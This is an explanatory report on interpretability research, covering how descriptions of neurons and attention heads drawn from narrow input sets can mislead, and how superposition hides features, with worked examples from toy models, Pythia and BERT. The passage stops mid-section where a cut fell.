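# Describing a neuron or attention head from a narrow set of inputs, and how superposition hides the rest

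## Components, input distributions and what a description claims

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, by putting long lists of numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from that arithmetic. Researchers often study one small part at a time, watching it on some inputs and writing down what it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early work of this kind from 2015 and 2016, in which researchers inspected neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, line length, brackets or negation.

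The inputs used to describe a component often come from one task, one prompt template or one source of text, while the network was trained on much more varied text. A component that seems to detect dates in news stories may do something else in computer code. Several groups have since tested such descriptions on other inputs, and some were not accurate there.

In this report, a component is a neuron or an attention head. A component's input distribution is the collection of inputs on which someone observes it, along with how often each kind occurs. A narrow distribution contains only one kind of input. The training distribution is the full range of data the model learned from, or a public replica of it. A role description is a statement of what a component does, together with the inputs for which the statement should hold. In practice, people tend to leave out the inputs, but "this head copies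 names" is a much stronger claim than "on prompts of this template, this head copies names".

### What a neuron and an attention head compute

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each token. Each layer in turn reads these vectors and adds to them, and the model predicts the next token from the final vector.

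A neuron works on one token at a time. If x is the token's vector, the neuron computes

a = σ(w · x + b)

where w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant and σ is a function that turns most negative values into zero or something close to it. The number a is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a learned output vector, multiplied by a, to the token's vector. So at any given token a neuron contributes a single number, however many different things in the text might have raised it.

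An attention head moves information between tokens. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula, softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the "queries", "keys" and "values" that the head computes from the tokens' vectors, and d is the length of a query. It is easier to see what one head does after regrouping its weights into two products, W_QK and W_OV. For a current token i and the tokens j that it can look back to (itself included):

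score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / √d

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the available tokens

output(i) = the sum over j of weight(i, j) × W_OV xⱼ

The matrix W_QK is the QK circuit, which determines which tokens the head attends to. W_OV is the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes when it attends to those tokens. The attention weights always add up to one, so a head that attends more to one token must attend less to the others.

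Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave a small example in a 2023 Alignment Forum post. A model must predict the last letter of each of the strings ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. Two attention heads can do this by attending from the Q to earlier letters.

| Letter | Head 1: score | Head 1: writes | Head 2: score | Head 2: writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | nothing | 100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |
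| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |

On ACQ, head 1 scores C at 0 and both A and Q at −100,000, so practically all of its weight falls on C, and it writes T, the correct answer. Head 2 puts all its weight on A and writes nothing. On strings that begin with B, the two heads swap roles.

Researchers usually describe what a component responds to in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, and that the further a vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A component is monosemantic if it responds to one feature, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features or does several unrelated jobs. One suspected cause of polysemanticity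 is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

### How researchers describe a component

A common way to describe a neuron is to run a dataset through the model, collect the inputs that activate the neuron most, and look for what these top-activating examples share. This method takes little compute and is often persuasive, but it can only return examples that are in the dataset. For one neuron in BERT, an early transformer from Google, researchers found that each dataset suggested a different meaning.

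The natural way to study an attention head is to look at its attention pattern, the table of weights from each token to the others. Some patterns look like grammar. Kadem and Zheng recount how researchers found heads that linked verbs to their objects ("baked" to "cake") and pronouns to the people they stood for. They also describe experiments from 2019 in which researchers replaced attention patterns with very different ones and got the same predictions. An attention pattern shows which tokens a head attends to, but not whether the rest of the model uses the result.

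Researchers ablate a component by setting its contribution to zero or replacing it with its average over a dataset, then measure how much worse the model does. In one study that Kadem and Zheng review, researchers removed each of BERT's 144 heads in turn and found that most made little difference to the tasks tested. This is partly due to redundancy, since two heads that do the same job can each look dispensable while the other remains. But the result also depends on the inputs used, so a head that matters only for some other kind of text will look dispensable too.

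Replacing a component's output with its average makes the result depend on the dataset in another way. Suppose a head writes "this text is English" with strength 5 on English text and 0 on everything else, and the dataset is all English. The average is then 5, so the replacement changes nothing and the head looks useless, even though it is active on every input.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from whole activation vectors instead of single components. It is a second network that learns to approximate each vector as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the vector has entries. Training penalises both bad reconstructions and the use of many features at once, so nearly all features are zero on any one input. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to decades of work on sparse coding, and report that by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features this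 way from models with billions of parameters. An SAE can separate activity that a single neuron mixes together, but researchers still have to choose a dataset to train it on, and they commonly go back to top-activating examples to label its features.

### Why no amount of narrow data settles the matter

Suppose a researcher studying the two heads above has only ACQ and ADQ, the strings that begin with A. Head 2 attends to A in both strings and writes nothing, and the model still gets them right without it, so the obvious description is "idle". Now imagine a different head with the same attention scores that writes nothing for any letter. It matches head 2 in both attention and output on ACQ and ADQ. Only a string that begins with B distinguishes the two, because head 2 supplies the answer there.

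The same thing holds in general. Let D be any set of inputs, and let φ be a feature that is absent from every input in D, so that φ(x) = 0 for each x in D. Take two copies of a network that differ in one component only. In the first copy the component computes c(x). In the second it has an extra response to φ:

c′(x) = c(x) + h(φ(x)), with h(0) = 0

On every input in D, the extra term is zero, so c′(x) = c(x) and the rest of the network receives the same values from either component. Every observation on D is therefore the same for both, including top-activating examples, attention patterns, averages and the damage from ablation.

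A larger sample from D is more likely to include rare features, but it can't include features that never occur in D. If a feature occurs in one input in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 inputs will miss it about 90% of the time, and a sample of 30,000 will miss it about 5% of the time.

A researcher can get around this problem by adding other inputs, or by feeding the component artificial activations that no input in D would produce. They can also read the weights, which in the four-string example show plainly what head 2 would write in response to a C or a D. Reading the weights only works well when somebody knows how to interpret them, which is harder than it sounds.

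### Three ways for a description to be wrong

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a neuron that he might have called a golden retriever detector but that turns out to detect U-shaped floppy ears, which several kinds of dog have. The label is imprecise because it misidentifies the one feature the neuron detects. Photographs of golden retrievers would never reveal the mistake if the breed and the ears always appeared together. Revealing it would require a photograph of a spaniel, or of a retriever with its ears out of the frame.

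A label can also be too narrow for a component that does a general job. Suppose a head finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. A researcher who tests the head only on prompts with recurring people's names will say that it copies names, which is true of every prompt in the set. The researcher's account of the mechanism may need little change beyond a wider scope.

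The worst error is a label that misses a component's unrelated functions. Olah imagines a neuron that seems to detect numbers divisible by seven but that mostly does other things on a broader distribution, and activates more strongly for them. Rewording "divisible by seven" can't cover those other functions. The correct description is a list, and its length can't be inferred from the narrow data. This error also does the most damage in practice, because someone who removes the neuron to change how a model handles multiples of seven will disturb behaviour they have never examined. It is the only one of the three errors that requires the component to be polysemantic.

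### An account of arithmetic that fell apart

Olah drew these distinctions in comments under Shlegeris's post, which objected to some of Olah's earlier work. In 2021 he and his colleagues had described transformers with one layer of attention heads and no neurons as collections of two kinds of rule. One kind predicts the next token from the current token alone. The other, the "skip-trigram", has the form "if the current token is Y and X came earlier, make Z more likely". They held that one could read these rules directly from the weights, without running the model.

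The four strings are a counterexample. Knowing any single earlier letter leaves the chance of a final T at 50%, so no sum of rules about single letters gives the right answer. The two heads succeed because more attention to one letter leaves less for the others. The effect of head 1's score of 0 for C therefore depends on whether A or B came first, and understanding that entry requires looking at the others.

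Shlegeris added a hypothetical case closer to a real language model, a head that mainly looks at nouns in news articles and suggests related nouns. Those suggestions would be wrong in a file of Python code, so there the head attends strongly to Python keywords and writes nothing. A researcher who goes through the head's weights rule by rule, or who watches it only on news, will miss that it switches off in code. He concluded that models' internals are closely tied to facts about their data, and that interpretability researchers should accept this and work with it.

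Olah liked the example but drew a different lesson from it, using an analogy with molecular biology. Proteins tend to bind to other proteins, and one with a higher binding affinity can block another. His "global story" of this is a table of affinities plus the rule that the stronger binder blocks the weaker one, while his "on distribution story" is a table of which proteins block which others in practice.

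Suppose X has an affinity of 9 for some site, Y has 5 and Z has 2, and X and Y never occur together. The second table will record that X blocks Z and that Y blocks Z, but it will have no entry for X against Y. If X and Y ever do meet, the table won't help, while the affinities show that X would block Y. As Olah points out, a global story plus a list of what occurs together yields an on-distribution summary. In this example, we can't work backwards from the blocking table to the affinities, because the table fits any affinities for X and Y above 2.

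He cares about this because of safety. He wants to know how models will behave on inputs unlike any that people have studied, and one of his biggest worries is explanations that hold on a narrow set of inputs and fail on others. In the early days of Anthropic, he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He immediately saw interesting patterns and began to form partial explanations. When he went back to the full training distribution, the explanations no longer held. All the components to which he had assigned a role were also doing other things, "often primarily doing other things". He suspected that a good explanation existed but that nobody could reach it without first dealing with superposition.

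This is thin evidence. Olah called the investigation very casual, and in his comment he doesn't name a model, list any components or give measurements. We can't tell how many components had several unrelated jobs and how many had one general job that was labeled too narrowly, although his wording suggests the former. The anecdote does show that an experienced researcher can find a narrow account convincing and then abandon it after seeing other data. Olah was far more troubled that the account had misled him about the general situation than that it was incomplete.

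### The case for narrow study

Nobody in the exchange thought researchers should ignore the data. Olah compared studying a model to reverse-engineering a computer program, where traces of the program running are extremely useful. Data also help to separate what a model does usefully from what it does by accident. Some of the skip-trigrams in the 2021 work looked like bugs, but only a comparison with real text, or with some task, could identify them as bugs. Olah acknowledged that his worries might be misplaced, and he expected people to make a lot of progress on that kind of understanding by restricting attention to a narrow distribution.

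Another participant asked whether his own best-known result, on induction heads, had the same weakness. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed. Such heads also do other things, so the standard account describes their behavior only on a particular distribution, though a far larger one than the prompts used for indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". Olah moderately disagreed. He thought that most induction heads are primarily induction heads, perhaps with a little else mixed in, and that "mostly monosemantic" is good enough for many purposes. If the other functions are minor, the weights for them are proportionally small, and a simple analysis is still mostly right.

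That seems correct, but "mostly monosemantic" is a claim about a broad distribution of inputs, and narrow data cannot support it. Olah based it on an informal look at how these heads behave on many random examples from a dataset. A researcher who has seen only one task cannot justify the same assumption, and it would have been false for the arithmetic components.

A researcher at Redwood Research then asked whether the worry was that studying a real model on a narrow distribution might be no better than training a small toy model on that distribution and interpreting the toy. The researcher mostly thought it was not clearly better, and suggested, as a default, picking a distribution, training a model on it and interpreting the result. After skimming at least 10,000 passages of web text, the researcher also found the exact indirect-object task rather far from anything a language model has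 much reason to be good at. The researcher's one reservation was that people will want to know why a particular real model behaves strangely on some narrow set of inputs, and the answer will probably have to refer to what the model does on a broader set.

Olah replied that he might prefer the toy model of the two. It was trained only on the narrow distribution, so it has not learned other jobs that the researcher's inputs would fail to reveal, and an explanation of it is more likely to be true. But a small task may leave a model with so much spare capacity that it does not need superposition, and it is unclear how closely its features and circuits resemble those of a large language model.

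## How superposition hides features from a narrow set of inputs

Whether a network needs superposition depends on how many features are worth representing, how many dimensions it has for them, and how often each feature occurs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explores this in networks small enough that their features can be drawn on paper. Its results also suggest why a component that does several things can look simple on a narrow dataset.

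### The toy model

The input to the network is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector h with m entries and then tries to recover the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix of learned weights, and b is a list of learned constants called biases. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each column Wᵢ of W is the direction that represents feature i in the compressed vector. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared differences between x and x′, and it can make errors on some features count more than errors on others.

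The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the dot product Wᵢ · Wⱼ, which is how much feature j adds to the reading of feature i. When i and j differ, this is interference, and it is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. But m dimensions allow only m perpendicular directions, so if there are more than m features, the network has to leave some out or let some overlap.

Without the ReLU, overlap never lowers the loss, so the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. Elhage and colleagues found that the network with a ReLU does the same when every feature is always present. But as they made the features sparser, the trained networks represented more of them, first in pairs pointing in opposite directions and later in triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes.

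### What it costs two features to share a dimension

Suppose the network stores two features in one dimension as h = x₁ − x₂, so that the features point in opposite directions. If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 0.8, then h is 0.8. The network reads feature 1 as 0.8 and feature 2 as ReLU(−0.8), which is 0, and both readings are right. If feature 2 is also present, with a value of 0.6, then h is 0.2 and the network reads 0.2 and 0. Both readings are now too low by 0.6, the smaller of the two values.

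Let p be the probability that a given feature is present, and q the probability that both features are present. If the network ignores feature 2, its average squared error is p/3, because the square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3. (A well-chosen bias reduces this a little when features are rare.) If the features share, the error is zero unless both are present. When both are present, the error is twice the square of the smaller value, which also averages 1/3, so the overall average is q/3.

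If the two features are independent and each is present 5% of the time, the chance q that both are present is 0.25%, and sharing causes about a twentieth as much error as dropping a feature. Sharing causes no error if the features never occur together, and has no advantage over dropping one if they always do.

Elhage and colleagues saw the same tendency in training. When they generated features that never occurred together, the networks gave them overlapping directions, usually opposite ones. Features that tended to occur together ended up at right angles if there was room and close together if there wasn't. When there was least room, the network merged them into a single direction.

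Features can share a component with the least interference when they seldom occur in the same input, as with Korean text and Java code. Superposition therefore tends to combine such features in one component. Because the inputs in a narrow dataset resemble one another, the dataset will tend to contain one of these features and leave out the others. This effect on narrow datasets is an inference from the toy model, and Elhage and colleagues did not measure it.

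A narrow set of inputs would hide some of a component's features even if features shared components at random, because any one kind of text lacks most features. The toy model suggests that the problem is worse, because the features that tend to share a component are ones a researcher is unlikely to see together.

Elhage and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in a related experiment, where they trained a larger network on two sets of features, with the features in each set always occurring together. The network as a whole was in superposition, but the features within each set were nearly perpendicular. If real networks are like this, a researcher studying one kind of input might be able to treat its features as if they were not in superposition, and use simpler methods. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) extends the idea to attention heads, hypothesizing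 that training makes the features a head needs for one task nearly perpendicular. That would make the task easier to explain, but a researcher looking only at the task's inputs would see little sign of the head's other features.

### A detector that works on three features out of five

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to store five equally important features in two dimensions, with each feature present 5% of the time. The networks arranged the features in a regular pentagon. When features are this rare, about 90% of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one, so a feature usually has no other feature to interfere with.

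Now take five vectors of length 1, spaced 72° apart, and a ReLU neuron of the kind described earlier, with the first vector, W₁, as its weights and no bias. Let each feature have a value of 1 when it is present.

| Features present | Total along the first direction | Unit's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 3 | −0.809 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
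| 1 and 3 | 0.191 | 0.191 |

The unit will look like a perfect detector of feature 1 to a researcher whose dataset contains only features 1, 3 and 4, one at a time, because its outputs are 1, 0 and 0. But it outputs 0.618 when features 2 and 5 occur together without feature 1, and only 0.191 when feature 1 occurs with feature 3. No threshold on the output can therefore separate all inputs with feature 1 from those without it.

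The researcher's dataset included features 1 and 3, but never in the same input. A dataset can cover every feature and still be too narrow if it leaves out combinations of them.

Trained networks reduce interference by using a slightly negative bias to cut off small positive readings, and by lengthening the vectors to compensate. In the pentagon, giving each vector a squared length of 1.447 and setting the bias to −0.447 makes the unit output 1 for feature 1 alone and 0 for any other single feature. Someone who tested the five features one at a time would find that the unit detects feature 1 perfectly. But the unit outputs 0.447 when features 2 and 5 are present without feature 1, and it outputs 0 when features 1 and 3 are present together, missing feature 1 completely.

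A two-dimensional example exaggerates how much features overlap. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of around 0.03, and the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The interference from one feature may be too weak to notice, but interference from many features at once can add up. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately harmful changes to the input once superposition had formed. An attacker can distort the reading of one feature by slightly changing all the features that overlap with it, and an ordinary dataset is unlikely to contain such an input.

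### How often the other features occur

In the pentagon example, all inputs are equally likely. In real text, some features are far more common than others, and this imbalance can make a description wrong about most of what a component does.

Suppose a neuron responds to feature A with an activation of 1 and to feature B with an activation of 0.5. A occurs once in 10,000 tokens of ordinary text and B once in 1,000, and they never occur on the same token. A researcher studies the neuron with a prompt template that always contains A and never contains B. The neuron fires on A in every prompt and on nothing else, so it looks like an A detector. In 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, the picture is different:

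| Measure | From A | From B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firings | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Total activation | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| Total squared activation | 1 | 2.5 | 29% |

Which share is the right one depends on what the researcher wants to know, but A is in the minority by all three measures.

Broad data doesn't necessarily reveal that the neuron also responds to B. A million tokens of ordinary text contain about 100 occurrences of A and 1,000 of B, and every A activates the neuron more strongly than any B. The 20 top-activating examples will therefore all be A. To find B, the researcher has to look at weaker activations too.

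Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found a milder version of this problem in Pythia, a family of open language models. They used probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a model's activations, and limited each probe to a few neurons. One neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers very well, scoring above 0.95 on a measure where 1 is perfect. But titles made up less than half of the tokens on which it fired. The rest were section headings, which barely affected the score because they were such a small part of the non-title text.

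That neuron had one fairly general function, and its label was too narrow. The same arithmetic applies when a neuron's other firings are unrelated to its label.

### Features hidden in weak activations

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for neurons that recognise word pairs such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the two words taken separately. For each of 21 pairs, they compared text containing the pair with text in which one of its words appeared next to some other word. Many individual neurons distinguished the two kinds of text almost perfectly. But the comparison included no other text, and on a much wider body of text the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences.

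One neuron in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, responded to "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other things. Gurnee and colleagues warned that someone who read only its top 20 examples would miss nearly all of this. Even the top examples depended on how much text was sampled. The researchers first used 300 million tokens, but in a sample of 10 billion, 16 of the top 20 examples were fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

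A model can still get a clear signal from such neurons by combining them. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security" and mostly did not respond to either word without the other. Each also responded to many other things, sometimes more strongly, but those things mostly differed from neuron to neuron. The sum of the three activations therefore separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word sequence the researchers observed. For instance, if each neuron has an activation of 1 on "social security", the total is 3. An unrelated phrase that drives one neuron to 1.5 and the others to 0 gives a total of 1.5.

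Word pairs suit this arrangement because only one pair can end at any given token. The features therefore never occur together, which is when sharing does the least harm in the toy model. Gurnee and colleagues believed they had found the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. They also found large input weights and strongly negative biases in the early layers, as the theory predicts. However, the researchers added up the three neurons themselves, so their result shows that the information is there but not whether later layers use it in the same way.

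A feature can also have no neuron that seems to represent it. In 2023, Anthropic researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the neuron activations of a small one-layer transformer, and one of the features it learned responded to Hebrew. They searched the top-activating examples of every neuron for Hebrew script and found none. The neuron with the most similar activity had a correlation of only 0.1 with the feature, and it responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A researcher reading top examples neuron by neuron would have concluded that the model had no Hebrew feature.

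The Hebrew feature was not an accident of one training run, since a second model trained from a different random starting point had a closely matching feature. Different languages rarely appear in the same passage, so their features can also share neurons with little interference. Hebrew text weakly activated many neurons that responded most strongly to other inputs.

These demonstrations were striking in 2023, when researchers did not yet know whether the toy model described anything real. Interpretability researchers now largely take this picture of neurons for granted. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) simply describe a transformer's neuron layers as made up of many polysemantic neurons in superposition. They are still looking for an equivalent of the Hebrew feature in attention, something hidden in the weak activity of many heads that each appear to do something else.

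Later work has also raised doubts about the details of the toy model. Training penalises it for any positive interference, whereas real networks may learn to ignore small amounts. Google DeepMind found that sparse autoencoders that round small activations down to zero outperformed ones that do not. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, a 2024 blog post, cites this as evidence that the toy model is wrong on this point, although the DeepMind researchers did not interpret their result that way.

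In the frequency example, the neuron's weak response to B might be a useful signal, or it might be interference that the rest of the model ignores. Researchers can't tell which by counting activations. They have to change the response to B and see whether the model's output changes, which requires inputs that contain B.

### Polysemantic components without superposition

The same blog post objects to treating "polysemantic" and "in superposition" as synonyms. Researchers observe polysemanticity in individual components, such as the post's example of neurons in vision models that respond to both poetry and dice. Superposition is one explanation for it, and concerns a whole layer. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must respond to more than one feature. But a neuron that responds to several features doesn't prove that the layer represents more features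 than it has neurons.

Luger and colleagues argue that attention heads and neurons differ here. A head can be polysemantic without superposition, they say, and a neuron cannot.

A neuron multiplies one fixed output vector by its activation. Suppose a neuron responds to both poetry and dice. If its activation is 0.7 in both cases, it contributes the same vector for a poem as for a pair of dice, so later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. Luger and colleagues call this superposition by definition.

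A head applies a whole matrix, W_OV, to the tokens it attends to, so its output can point in many directions. In one small Pythia model, each head can write in 64 dimensions. A head could link the two halves of a long word and also measure the length of a line, writing each result along a different direction. A later component can then read either signal from this head alone. The two jobs still compete for attention when both have something to attend to, but their outputs need not interfere. Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 with several unrelated jobs, but they don't know whether superposition is involved.

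The argument about heads shows only that a head could keep its tasks separate in this way, and nobody has yet shown that a real head does. The argument about neurons is stronger and easier to test, because *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition.

Features don't always line up with neurons. Let A and B be the strengths of two features, each between 0 and 1. Neuron 1 computes 1 + A/2 + B/2, and neuron 2 computes 1 + A/2 − B/2. Neuron 1 responds to both features, so it is polysemantic. But there are two neurons for the two features, and the features' directions are at right angles, so a later layer can recover both exactly. Adding the two neurons' outputs and subtracting 2 gives A, and subtracting neuron 2's output from neuron 1's gives B.

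Luger and colleagues are right that neuron 1 isn't sufficient without another neuron, but this doesn't imply that the layer is in superposition, if superposition means having more features than dimensions. On inputs without B, neuron 1 would still appear to detect only A.

Training can produce such arrangements by chance. The post cites work in which the random starting weights assigned several features to one neuron and training then strengthened the overlap, even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Its author also saw small networks trained on simple tasks tend to arrive at polysemantic solutions, even when they were wide enough to solve the task perfectly. A calculation may also require mixed neurons. One way to multiply x by y is to compute (x + y)² and (x − y)², subtract the second from the first, and divide by 4. A neuron that helps compute the first square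 will respond to both x and y.

A neuron might represent different features by how strongly it activates, with activations near 0.3 for poetry and near 1 for dice. A later layer could then distinguish the two without information from other neurons. This possibility contradicts the claim that one output direction can't distinguish two meanings. There is some evidence that strength can matter in this way. In one vision model, scaling up the activations of a middle layer changed the label for a picture from "cougar" to "fire screen". But the post's author thinks that networks represent much of their information as directions, and that such exceptions may account for little of their behaviour.

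A network could in principle have no features at all and memorise its data by packing arbitrary bits into its weights, much like a lookup table. Its neurons would respond to unrelated inputs, but not because the network represented more features than it had dimensions. The known constructions need such extremely precise weights that training is unlikely to find them.

The claim about neurons holds if features are directions and "superposition" covers any case where neurons have to be read together. Under the stricter definition, the claim is too strong. The post's author had no demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and expected superposition to explain a substantial part of what researchers see.

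The first mistake is the same whatever the cause, because a narrow dataset gives no evidence of the features missing from it. But the cause affects how a researcher can correct the mistake once they have broad data. They may be able to separate a head's functions by studying that head's output, whereas they will usually have to study a polysemantic neuron along with its neighbours.

### Features that span several heads

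A single job can also be spread across several heads. Researchers call this attention superposition, though they disagree about what counts as an example. If it is common, describing heads one at a time may fail even with a broad set of inputs, because no single head does the whole job.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, argue that superposition occurs in the attention layers of real language models. They point out that some heads do several things, such as a kind that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" but also handles acronyms and copying. They cite an attempt to interpret every head in a small GPT-2 model, which failed for more than 90% of them. They also note that several heads often contribute to the same feature in sparse autoencoders trained on an attention layer's output.

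None of this settles the question. A head with several jobs may have enough capacity for all of them, as Luger and colleagues point out, and a head that nobody can interpret may be doing something unfamiliar. Finding that several heads contribute to one feature is better evidence, but only if the feature the autoencoder found is a real unit of the model's computation.

He and colleagues trained Lorsa, which consists of thousands of simple heads, to replace the attention layers of a small Pythia model. They then counted how many original heads it took to account for 90% of each simple head's output. About half of the simple heads needed one original head, about a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. In their main text, they put the share that spans several heads at about 25%, which doesn't match the half implied by these figures, unless they mean only those that need three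 or more.

Such a count is hard to interpret because the original heads may share a job that is visible in each of them, rather than one that no single head reveals. In one example, a simple head that does induction for the word "you" draws almost equally on two original heads, both of which are induction heads.

A controlled experiment can avoid some of this uncertainty. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes transformers trained on artificial sequences whose correct computation is known. The sequences required several independent calculations, which the models represented in separate, perpendicular parts of their vectors. Some heads specialised in one calculation, but others combined to perform one, and some contributed to several.

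This can happen because later layers receive only the sum of what the heads write. Suppose that the sum should contain 2 times a signal from the previous token, minus 1 times the same signal from the token before it. One head could attend entirely to the previous token and multiply by 2, while another attends entirely to the earlier token and multiplies by −1. Both would be easy to describe. But a head that splits its attention 80% to 20% and multiplies by 4, together with one that splits it 40% to 60% and multiplies by −3, gives the same result:

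previous token: 0.8 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 2

earlier token: 0.2 × 4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1

Someone who looked at either head alone would see a vague attention pattern and no obvious purpose. The experiment shows that training can produce such arrangements even when the features themselves don't overlap, but not how often this happens in models trained on ordinary text.

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected some attention features were spread across heads but had no confirmed example in a real large language model. They wanted to see a behaviour that is hard to identify in any single head but clear when a few heads are viewed together. They also doubted that existing toy models of attention superposition, including Anthropic's own, capture something real heads do.

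The closest thing to such an example is in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026). The researchers split the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, each of which can extend across all the heads in a layer. In the layer they studied, one head gave about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and most of the other heads also attended to it to some extent. A single pair of pieces seemed to be responsible for this attention. When the researchers ablated one of the pair, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Ablating other pieces of the same kind had no distinguishable effect.

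This is good evidence that several heads in a real model share one mechanism. It falls short of what Luger and colleagues asked for, because the behaviour was already visible in the strongest head. Bushnaq and colleagues also prefer to reserve the term "attention head superposition" for layers that spread their computations over a smaller number of heads, and they note that this might not happen in general.

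Bushnaq and colleagues also found a piece that responds to punctuation, brackets, line breaks and a few common words, and helps direct most of the layer's heads, including the strongest one, towards earlier boundaries in the text. A test on short lists of nouns could easily miss this, and the strongest head would look as if it only attended to the previous token.

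## A BERT neuron that seemed to mean something different in each dataset

Researchers at Google gave BERT several hundred thousand sentences and read the ones that most strongly activated individual neurons in its last layer. Many of the neurons seemed to have a clear meaning, but *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports that the meaning often changed completely when the researchers switched to another dataset.

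The main example is neuron 221. On Quora data, its top-activating sentences were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On Wikipedia passages, they described dated events, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940 and a football club discussing a new stadium in June 2006. On novels, they described characters taking something out, such as a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat. The model was the same each time, so a researcher who had used only Quora would have had a plausible label about songs and no evidence against it.

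### How the researchers looked for patterns

The study used 624,712 texts: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other pieces of Wikipedia text and 198,085 sentences from novels. BERT puts a marker token at the start of every input, and the study used that token's final vector, which has 768 entries, as the embedding of the whole sentence. "Neuron 221" is one of those entries.

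They also tested random directions. The activation of a direction v on a sentence with embedding e is the dot product e · v. For a neuron, v has a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, while a random direction combines all 768 entries of e.

Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten sentences picked at random. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Two of them judged each set, and a pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

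| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Sentences fitting the pattern, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

The patterns included military conflict, school districts, relationship advice, flirtation and very long sentences. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets, whereas a neuron with one consistent meaning would have one.

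The average of 2.5 is hard to interpret. The paper describes the totals as 25 neurons and 33 random directions, but its counts for each dataset add up to the same totals. These therefore seem to be sets from one dataset each, rather than neurons that the annotators followed through all four. A set could also contain several patterns, and two annotators could describe the same set differently, so some of the 2.5 may have nothing to do with changing the dataset.

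The samples are also small. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the study reports no confidence intervals. A standard formula gives 95% intervals of about 61–91% for neurons, 66–91% for random directions and 6–31% for random sentences. The gap between top-activating and random sentences is therefore well supported. Neurons and random directions look alike, but the data can't rule out a moderate difference.

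### Why a random direction can look meaningful

People found patterns in the top sentences for randomly chosen directions as often as they did for neurons, even though nobody trained BERT to use those directions. A pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent the pattern.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes, the first being differences between the datasets. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its embedding with high accuracy, so the four datasets occupy largely separate regions of the embedding space. The top sentences in each dataset therefore come from different regions and need not be about the same thing.

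This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they appear at all. The researchers attribute that to clustering. BERT gives similar sentences similar embeddings, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often close together. An invented example with two coordinates shows how this works.

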